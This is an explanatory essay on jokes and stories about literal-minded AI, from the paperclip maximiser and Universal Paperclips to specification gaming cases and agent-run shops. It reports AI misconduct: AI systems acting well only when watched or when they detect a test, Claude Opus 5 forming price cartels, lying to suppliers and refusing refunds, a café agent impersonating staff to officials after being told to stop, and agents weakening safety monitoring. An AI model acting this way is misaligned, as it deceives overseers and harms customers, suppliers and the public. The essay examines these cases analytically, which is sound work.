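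In Yudkowsky's version, nobody asks for paperclips or programs the AI to make them. Training goes wrong in some unforeseen way and leaves the AI with the goal of making a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Less Wrong renamed its entry "Squiggle Maximizer" because so many readers pictured a badly instructed factory robot instead.

### Playing the villain

Lantz, who directed the Game Center at New York University, began *Universal Paperclips* to teach himself the programming language JavaScript. It is a clicker game, a genre in which the player clicks a button to make a number go up and then buys things that make it go up faster. Y Combinator's *Frank Lantz* (2018) describes it as a game "in which you're an AI that makes paperclips."

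The game starts as a business. The screen is nearly all plain text, and each click of a button marked "Make Paperclip" makes one. The player sells the paperclips, adjusts the price, buys wire and advertising, and soon buys machines that do the clicking. As production grows, the AI's human supervisors grant it points of trust, which the player spends on processors and memory. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the AI then practises game theory to learn to dominate the stock market, and earns the money for bigger machines far faster than it could by selling paperclips.

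The player can also win trust by doing good. Curing cancer earns ten points and curing male baldness twenty. With enough trust, the player can release the HypnoDrones, "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors" that put the whole world under the AI's control by a method the game never explains.

At that moment the price, the customers and the supervisors disappear from the screen. A figure for the matter available on Earth, about six octillion grams, replaces them. The player builds drones to gather the matter, other drones to turn it into wire, factories to turn the wire into paperclips, and solar farms to power everything, until the figure reaches zero.

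In the last part, set in space, the player launches von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves, and divides limited points among their abilities, such as speed, exploration and self-copying. Some of the copies abandon the goal of making paperclips, and the player has to fight these "Drifters". After they lose, their leader sends the "ClipMaker" an offer of a fresh start in another universe. A player who refuses takes apart the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own memory and processors for the last scraps of wire, and makes the final paperclips by clicking the original button. The total is 3 × 10⁵⁵. Reaching that number from one takes about 184 doublings, compared with the five doublings of the apprentice's brooms under his axe.

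The game turns the player into the optimiser mainly by leaving things off the screen. Soares explained the broom's behaviour by the terms missing from its score, and in the game, the missing terms are missing panels. No panel counts people, so when humanity ends, most players probably just notice a tidier layout. No one has misread an instruction either. The player knows what paperclips are for and how many anyone could use, but keeps making them because the number is going up.

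The player is also a more devious machine than those in the television comedies, which rarely hide anything. In Lantz's game, the player cures cancer to be able to release the drones later, and the supervisors cannot tell that the motive isn't kindness.

In the preface to his *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz also calls the player the villain, and remarks that humanity "basically goes down without a fight". He thinks the Drifters are the hero, if the game has one, because they are different and keep changing while the player can't. He adds that he isn't making a moral claim, since a game needs an opponent and a few twists. The war with the Drifters is still a good joke on the maximiser, which builds machines to pursue its goal and then finds them pursuing a different one. Bostrom argues that a mind will keep its own goal, but this doesn't guarantee that its copies will keep it too.

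Rhizome's reviewer didn't feel like the AI. After a few hours of play and sore joints, the player seemed more like an amateur researcher who has let a boxed AI use some spare computing power. That fits the later stages, in which the player spends a lot of time watching numbers change. Players can also learn only so much from the compulsion to keep playing, because they are curious about what the next button does, and a real maximiser wouldn't be. They can also close the tab, and the people they kill exist only as text.

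### The objection that the picture is silly

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case against such stories in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought they made two absurd assumptions. One was that humans gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would be "so moronic" that they gave it control of the universe without testing it. The other was that an AI "so brilliant" that it could work out how to rewire brains would be "so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker considered working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, so he thought a machine that misunderstood a request for paperclips wouldn't be clever enough to turn the planet into them.

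In a 2019 debate on Facebook with Stuart Russell and others, Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards in it. He said engineers would also build in a way to add terms to the objective whenever the machine did something bad that they hadn't foreseen, much as people pass laws.

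The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason, which Lantz paraphrases in the same essay. Hanson calls the paperclipper "a cartoonish extreme" because he can't imagine any competitive environment that would favour it. He expects companies to make AIs that act as though they share human values, because those products sell, and he expects the AIs to pick up the values roughly as children do.

Pinker's objection works well against the malted genie and against the retold version of the maximiser, in which somebody orders paperclips and gets a planet full of them. It doesn't work against Bostrom, who had already allowed for it. In the 2003 paper he suggests enlisting the superintelligence to find out "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the danger from clumsy wording, but he warns that this is no reason for complacency about the machine's top goal. His maximiser hasn't misunderstood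 its programmers, who made the mistake themselves, and it could presumably explain what people use paperclips for.

LeCun's reply is harder to dismiss, since engineers do patch their systems and most of the patches hold. But the user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump also kept patching, and each patch left other disasters possible. Adding terms later also requires a machine that lets people do so, and Bostrom's resists. LeCun would no doubt answer that a competent engineer wouldn't build such a machine, so the two sides disagree about how hard it is to avoid building one. Hanson's argument depends on whether acting as though one shares human values leads to sharing them. It doesn't in *Universal Paperclips*, where the AI cures baldness and still goes on to turn the universe into paperclips.

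### A genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, gave the standard answer to Pinker's kind of objection in a 2013 essay, five years before Pinker's book. The essay's title, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", became a slogan.

Bensinger imagines someone who wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that an AI too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and that nobody built this one to be cruel, so the disaster must be impossible. The wisher has overlooked the possibility that the AI understood the wish but had other priorities.

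A machine can know what people want without having any motive to provide it. Suppose a machine scores 1 for every paperclip. It can make 100 in a way that its owner likes, or 1,000 in a way that would horrify the owner, and it is quite certain which the owner would prefer. That knowledge doesn't change the scores. The owner's preference matters to the machine's choice only because it affects what the owner may do. If the owner is watching and has a 95% chance of stopping the larger plan, that plan is worth 50 paperclips on average, so the machine makes 100 and appears to behave well. If the chance of being stopped falls to 10%, the larger plan is worth 900, so the machine chooses it. A better understanding of people makes this machine more dangerous, because it can judge more accurately when they are paying attention.

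Bensinger argues that it is hard to program a machine to do what its makers mean, because they have to do so at the start, while it is still too simple to understand them. By the time it can understand them, it already evaluates everything by whatever they managed to write down. An instruction to replace the old goal with the right one later would have to go into the same early program and could contain the same kind of mistake.

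People are in a similar position. A 2017 MIRI research agenda points out that they have learned what natural selection "intended" sex for but have not given up contraceptives as a result. Till Eulenspiegel is a comic example, since he knew that the baker wanted bread but took his words literally anyway.

### What language models changed

Bensinger assumed that the goal would come first and the understanding later. With language models, the understanding came first. Early ones were trained only to continue a text, so they might respond to a request with more requests instead of an answer. In January 2022, OpenAI announced models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that were much better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, and made them the default for its customers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith*, host Dwarkesh Patel says that GPT-4, released in 2023,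 doesn't seem like a paperclipper and understands human values.

The researcher Matthew Barnett thought that MIRI should admit to a surprise. In Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he is careful not to accuse anyone of having predicted that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. He separates three things that a safe genie would need:

- The machine has an accurate picture of human values somewhere inside it.
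- People can get at that picture, by asking how good or bad an outcome would be and receiving a reliable answer.
- The machine acts on those values.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected the machine to understand what people want, and worried about whether it would act on that understanding. But he thinks MIRI also expected the middle step to be hard. In his view GPT-4 had come close, with roughly an ordinary person's judgement. GPT-4 generally did what he intended instead of what he had literally said, and he didn't expect AIs in the near future to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

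Barnett's main evidence is Soares's talk about Mickey's broom. Soares told his audience that the first difficulty was everything Mickey had left out of the score, and asked how people could make sure they had specified the right objectives. Barnett also reinterprets Bensinger's slogan. On this reading, the genie cares far too much about the goal its programmers gave it and is indifferent only to what they meant, so a better way of writing down what they meant would be real progress.

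Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have only crude and unreliable ways of shaping what an AI wants, and the more complicated the goal, the more can go wrong. An AI that answers moral questions sensibly has shown that it can predict what humans say about morality. Yudkowsky didn't find much hope in that, and he regarded the success of deep learning as bad news overall, because nobody can see what goes on inside such systems.

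Other readers argued about how useful an accessible store of human values is. One summed up Barnett's position as saying that a very short program could now point a powerful AI at roughly the right goal by telling it to ask GPT what is good. A commenter on MIRI's side replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would also be very short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter rejected the comparison because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model within the AI could follow all of its reasoning and comment on every step.

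Both sides can find support in the old texts. Bostrom's paper and MIRI's agenda distinguished knowing from caring years before GPT-4, but Soares's talk is mostly about the incomplete score. People at MIRI also admitted that they got one prediction wrong. They had expected that machines wouldn't become this good with language until they were close to surpassing humans at everything.

But few lay people have read MIRI's agenda. Someone who knew only the malted genie, Amelia Bedelia and the retold paperclip story would have expected advanced AI to be bad at working out what people mean. That expectation was mostly wrong. Models still miss things nobody told them, as they did in the butter experiment of 2025, but such mistakes have become a poor reason to fear the more capable models, which make fewer of them. The comic stories did more than the thought experiment's inventors to mislead people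 about how well AI would understand them.

### Marks for pleasing the grader

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and did a great deal to make chatbots follow intent. Field reports in *Sock puppets* (2026) that Christiano and Hinton now call the method a temporary band-aid. It teaches a model to get a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help. Hinton made Bensinger's point more simply, saying that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things".

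Christiano told the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as putting it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. That figure depends on how soon much stronger systems arrive and how developers train them. The argument about scores does not depend on his forecast.

A machine can go wrong without misunderstanding anything. Suppose a grader marks 100 answers and judges 95 correctly, but on the other five prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a right one. A model that always tries to help will score 95, but one that works out what the grader likes can score 100. Training strengthens whatever scores higher. To get the last five marks, the second model has to understand people better than the first does.

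Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI tried to measure this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They suspected that training on scores causes it, because paying attention to the grader brings a high reward under almost any scoring rule, just as resources are said to help with almost any goal. They took four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a training run without safety training. They gave each snapshot invented documents about the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as the user or the law, then looked at which one it tried to please. If they were right, the later snapshots should have leaned further toward the grader.

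The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, and one failed replication can't show which is typical.

The news about behaviour is also encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, as LeCun would have predicted of competent engineers. It is hard to know how much to conclude from this, because *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when somebody is testing them and already adjust to what they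 think the evaluator wants. The paperclip machine in the worked example would also have passed a test while its owner was watching. Interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for specification gaming to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

Patel summarizes the goal of that work as a superintelligence that does what we ask in the way we mean it, which is what everyone in the wish tales wanted from the genie. Only one part of the comic picture still holds, the gap between the score and its purpose, as with the robot arm that turned the red brick upside down. The failure to understand was funnier, and it made the mistake easy to see. Anyone can see that a man has become a milkshake, but a model that has learned to please its graders gives answers that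 look good to them, so its mistakes are harder for them to notice.

Peggy Parish got closer to this than most, though surely not on purpose. Her character Amelia Bedelia gets nearly every chore wrong, but her employers keep her on because they like her pie.

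## Real AI failures told as funny stories

The paperclip maximiser is hypothetical, but AI researchers also tell many funny stories about real programs. In the best known, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and repeatedly caught fire, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

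The researchers had assumed that a high score meant a good race. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain the risk of giving a program points along the way to make a task easier to learn. These points can change which behaviour scores best unless they take a special mathematical form, which roughly means adding points for progress and subtracting them when it is lost. Suppose the game measured the boat's position from 0 at the start to 100 at the finish, and gave points only for changes in that number. Going from 40 to 50 would add 10 points and drifting back to 40 would subtract 10, so a full circle would earn nothing. In *CoastRunners*, the boat can hit the targets for more points whenever they reappear, so it can keep scoring without ever finishing.

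Few real systems are more like the comic servant than this program, which follows the score to the letter and keeps circling while on fire. It lacks only the servant's escalation, since the hundredth lap does no more damage than the first. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's article, called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but warned that the same kind of mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. Both later helped to found Anthropic, which has since published some funny AI failures of its own.

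### Creatures that fall over

Many of the older stories come from digital evolution, in which a researcher scores a large set of varied programs, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats the process many times. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked people in the field for their best anecdotes, received 90, and published 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They compare the results to stories in which a genie grants "the letter of a request" in a way nobody expected.

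In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during a ten-second simulation. The creatures grew tall and stiff and fell over, which moved them fast enough to score well. Some added a somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and his attempted fix was funnier than the original failure. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some became motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures did nearly ten times better, so he watched them. Each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked off, toppled head first, and swung its foot into the air without jumping.

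GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the numbers came out in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to put in the wrong order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and then it and every other candidate received perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg wrote programs that slept forever.

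Lehman and colleagues also explain why such results circulated as jokes. The results usually spoiled the experiment, and a researcher's surprise is hard to fit into a scientific article. So researchers fixed the fault, left it out of the paper, and told the story at conferences, where it served as "comic relief during talks". The audience knew what the score measured and what the researcher had wanted, so the mismatch needed little explanation.

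These failures were also easier to laugh at because nothing real had broken. Robert Feldt evolved a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost at once it produced nearly perfect landings. The system was applying a braking force larger than the largest number the simulator could store, so the simulator recorded the force as zero. That force would have killed a real pilot, but the landings were only simulated.

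Telling these failures as jokes can encourage hindsight bias, though. Lehman and colleagues warn of this habit of overestimating how predictable something was once we know the answer. In Suls's model, a joke works when the audience sees why a surprising ending makes sense. A reader who has just seen why an empty list passes the test may conclude that the researchers were careless and that a more careful team would have foreseen the problem. Some of the people involved also took the failures badly. When William Punch's program packed all the atoms of a carbon molecule into a single point, the physicists working with him asked why it had violated the laws of physics. His team asked why their physics model hadn't ruled it out. The physicists corrected the model, the program broke a different law, and they ended the collaboration.

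In the same year, Victoria Krakovna put a list of specification gaming cases online and invited readers to send in more. Janelle Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) took similar stories to a general audience, with cartoons. The title is a chat-up line that a neural network generated. Shane told readers that AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough, not because it is too smart. This was a fair description of GenProg, which had no information about what sorting is for. Shane's explanation also suggests that the problem will shrink as machines improve.

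### Claudius and the metal cubes

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the butter experiment, put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The model was set up as an agent, meaning an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as email, search and payments. It chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. They called it Claudius.

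Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions given to the AI Claudius. It was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Anthropic, Claudius lost money because it was too nice, whereas a literal-minded shopkeeper with those orders might have become ruthless.

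An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others ordered them too. Claudius, which later described these orders as "specialty metal items", quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. A large purchase of cubes caused the steepest drop in its balance. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of about $85. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

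Claudius gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount. One of them questioned this, since employees made up 99% of the customers, and Claudius called this an excellent point. Any item with a margin below 25% would lose money on nearly every sale. Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to say yes. If so, the cause resembles the one Christiano described in Toronto, that a model learns to please whoever grades it. Claudius had orders to make a profit, but it acted as if it had to satisfy its customers.

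The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee said that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent worried emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April and made up a meeting in which security told it that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to running the shop.

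Nobody planned the episode as a joke, and Anthropic doesn't know what started it or why it ended. Claudius's long, detailed claims about the blazer can be funny even though they were simply wrong, whereas the boat had achieved a high score by unexpected means. Anthropic took the episode as a sign of how unpredictable models can be over long periods, and noted that similar confusion could distress the customers and colleagues of a real business.

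### A manager with the same faults

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius rarely had a losing week and opened machines in New York and London. It ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" after making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

Another of the changes resembled the Meeseeks episode. To stop Claudius giving things away, Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some mornings the staff found that the two agents had spent the night congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Cash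 ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, just as each new Meeseeks was no better than the last at teaching golf.

Anthropic's employees found new ways to take advantage of the agents. An engineer asked to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash offered a contract for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the price had risen to 90 cents, the shop would have owed the engineer $100. The agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

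The staff also voted on a name for the new chief executive. One employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a department had voted for "Big Dawg", and then had the name changed to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was the new head of the business. This is an easy slip in English, because "naming a chief executive" can mean giving one a name or giving somebody the job. It is the shop's closest parallel to the joke about the genie and the malted, though Claudius seems to have drifted from one meaning to the other during a conversation instead of picking the wrong one at the start.

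When the employees tired of these tricks, Anthropic handed the shop over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined the business. The reporters reversed the trick of Till Eulenspiegel, a servant who exploited his masters' reliance on his goodwill, by exploiting a servant with too much goodwill.

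### A café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then gave agents whole premises to run. AP (2026) reports that Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, took charge of a Stockholm café in mid-April 2026, while human baristas made the coffee. The café had taken in more than $5,700 by May but was struggling to turn a profit. *An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café*, a reprint of the AP story, says the company told Mona to run the place profitably, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona arranged electricity, internet and food permits, and advertised for staff. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for the tiny café.

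Mona bought too much because it forgot what it had already ordered. The enchanted broom made a similar mistake for a different reason: it knew the cauldron was full but wanted to be more certain. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for weeks has to rely on notes for anything that no longer fits, and it loses whatever it fails to write down or look up.

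Forgetting doesn't explain all of the agent's mistakes. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison quotes the company's account of how the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept going off, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. As in a farce, one attempted fix after another fails, and the agent has never seen the kitchen. The baristas displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

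The shelf is funny partly because Andon Labs paid for everything on it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a less cosy incident. The café's AI, Mona, emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. Its owners told it to stop, but it did it again in another employee's name. The officials hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. Willison calls these anecdotes amusing, but he also thinks such experiments can lose their appeal.

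The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles and games. Its website carries a slogan from Luna, the agent that runs the shop: "the most human kind of store". Luna hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

In August 2026, a worker at a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an AI agent, lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* explains that Luna had written the attendance policy, then forgotten it, and had to be told to look it up. Luna at first suggested only a formal warning, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. After further guidance, it recommended dismissal. Bernama (2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried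 it out. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

A rule-bound machine would have sent the warning after the first few late shifts. Luna forgot a rule it had written itself, unlike Colonel Guano, who remembered the rule about private property even with a nuclear war about to start. The old comedies would have prepared a viewer for a manager that was too strict about punctuality, but not for one that let three-quarters of the shifts start late.

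### Eleven broken agreements

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, where mistakes cost nobody real money. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Under its instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts towards the model's result.

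In a second version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. In July 2026 the company matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models competed under human pseudonyms, which hid which model was which but not the fact that all of them were AIs.

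All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the technology site TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest machine on the street.

The quarrel that followed had the structure of a sitcom plot. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus sent Sol an angry email accusing it of manipulation, but promised not to report it to management because Sol's conduct was competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified. Management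 answered every message by saying that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but it never acted.

Opus then learned to do the same thing more often. Vending Times (2026) counts 11 agreements broken by Opus, two by Sol and one by Kimi. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus also invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and moved towards price fixing after identifying that it could be illegal.

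Both of those articles wrongly present $11,182 as Opus's result in competition with the other models. It is Opus's average in the solo test, where it was a record at the time. The mistake suggests that Opus set its record by betraying its rivals, but the solo test has no rivals. The Japanese site TechFeed distinguishes the two results. In the July contest, Sol reportedly finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Opus came second even though it broke far more agreements than Sol.

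The company's own account, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but kept lying to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged those amounts. In another it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which saved Opus 5.5 about 26%.

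Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it had the highest average earnings at $15,515, well above Opus 5's old record. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions but earned less. Opus 5.5 lied freely and earned $9,235, which was also less than Opus 5. Lying can clearly save a model money on a particular order, but the totals don't show that a model has to lie to do well.

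Opus 5 resembles the literal granter more than Claudius does, because its instructions mention only the balance and it acts as though nothing else matters. Any human manager would assume that the owner also wanted the business to stay within the law. But Andon Labs had a reason to leave that out. It says it worded the scoring to tell the models exactly what to optimize for, and the test is partly meant to show what a model will do for a single number. The result is therefore more a fault in the model's conduct than an accident of wording. A model that notes that something may be illegal has understood the missing condition, so it is closer to Bensinger's genie than to the one that turned a man into a milkshake.

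The end-of-year notes of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could be used word for word in a joke about a deadpan optimiser. The notes, quoted in Claude World, listed "Refund Avoidance" among the model's successful strategies and recorded that this had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year".

| Case | Literal reading | Escalation | Deadpan optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Yes, it follows the score and ignores the race | No, every lap is the same | Yes |
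| Krcah's jumpers | Yes, twice | Yes, the repaired score produces a stranger cheat | Yes, though it has no manner at all |
| Claudius | No, it neglects its orders to please customers | Yes, one joke request leads to a stock of cubes | No, it is eager and sometimes upset |
| Stockholm café | No, it forgets what it has bought | A little, with the eggs and the tomatoes | No, it has no single goal it pursues to extremes |
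| San Francisco shop | No, it overlooks its own written rule | No | No, it is more lenient than a person |
| Opus 5 in the simulation | Partly, since it serves the stated goal and understands what is missing | Yes, one broken promise leads to others | Mostly, apart from the angry emails |

In October 2026 OpenAI reported yet another kind of misreading, by agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

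### From fool to rogue

Anthropic set the tone for the coverage of Claudius by making fun of its own product. It captioned a photograph of the shop "The future as a mini-fridge" and wrote that it would not hire Claudius. Willison introduced the story as "what could possibly go wrong?" news. The jokes were about incompetence, and Anthropic was comfortable making them because it thought better tools and smarter models would fix many of the mistakes. In the same report, it suggested that AI middle managers were plausibly on the way.

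It was largely right about the money. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with about $8,000, and the jokes turned to ruthlessness. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* called it a "very ruthless, but successful, capitalist". In July a TechCrunch headline described Opus 5 as becoming "downright ruthless", and LampLighter's *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026) repeated TechCrunch's verdict that the model had lied and colluded its way to being the best AI capitalist ever.

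These articles are still funny, but the target of the joke has changed. In about a year, the machine has gone from an innocent bungler like Amelia Bedelia to a trickster like Eulenspiegel. Readers of the Claudius story could feel cleverer than the shopkeeper, in the way Hobbes described. Few people would feel cleverer than Sol, whose one-cent betrayal is a good trick. The fool in that story is the management, with its useless stock reply.

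The change was less steady than that suggests. Two months after the ruthless capitalist, Bloomberg gave its story about Luna a playful headline, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In May, PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* recalled Claudius's collapse and looked forward to another: "So this should be good." The models in the real shops had to handle deliveries, kitchens and staff for months, while those in the simulation dealt only with text. Competence has risen unevenly, and there is still plenty of material for the older kind of joke. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

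The tone of these stories also bears little relation to who got hurt. On the benign violation view, the simulation should be the safest thing to laugh at, because the cheated suppliers and customers don't exist, yet it was the one described as "ruthless". The café's agent impersonated real people to real officials, but its case was told as a funny story about gloves and napkins.

The dismissal in San Francisco produced the most misleading headline of all. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) likened a killer robot to an AI shop manager that had been too forgetful to enforce its own rule and had first proposed a warning. Nate Soares had complained nine years earlier about newspapers that illustrate AI risk with the Terminator. This comparison was wrong in a new way, because the agent's mistake was being too lenient.

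By then, models' training data had begun to include descriptions of the tests. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 misbehaved again, after Opus 4.8 had behaved better, but rationalized its conduct. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, spent the simulated year questioning whether it was in an exam. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) tells this as a comedy and reports that Claude came 12th. The model recalled the paper describing the test, including how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

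The story is funny because the model's suspicions were mostly right. Its suppliers did not exist, and the published description of the test warns that suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt and that customers may demand refunds at any time. A nervous shopkeeper who suspects everyone of acting is a good comic character, but he is also a nuisance to the people running the test, who want to know how the model would behave in a real shop.

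Lehman and colleagues tell a much older story of this kind, about organisms made of computer code. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he moved each mutant into a separate test and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rates eventually began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test and stop copying themselves while they were in it. When Ofria made the test look more like their normal surroundings, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, which let enough of them pass. He finally solved the problem by measuring their copying rates in their normal surroundings instead of in a separate test.

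## Does laughter make a warning stick or make it trivial?

In *The Comedy of Computation* (2025), Benjamin Mangrum, who teaches literature at MIT, argues that jokes about computers helped make them seem ordinary. In the first decades after the 1950s, computers struck many people as cold, grim and likely to work against them. When Steve Jobs first showed the Apple Macintosh to the public in 1984, he had it tell a joke about IBM's mainframes: "Never trust a computer you can't lift." Mangrum says in MIT News' *Processing our technological angst through humor* that the joke made the machine seem "less forbidding, less evil".

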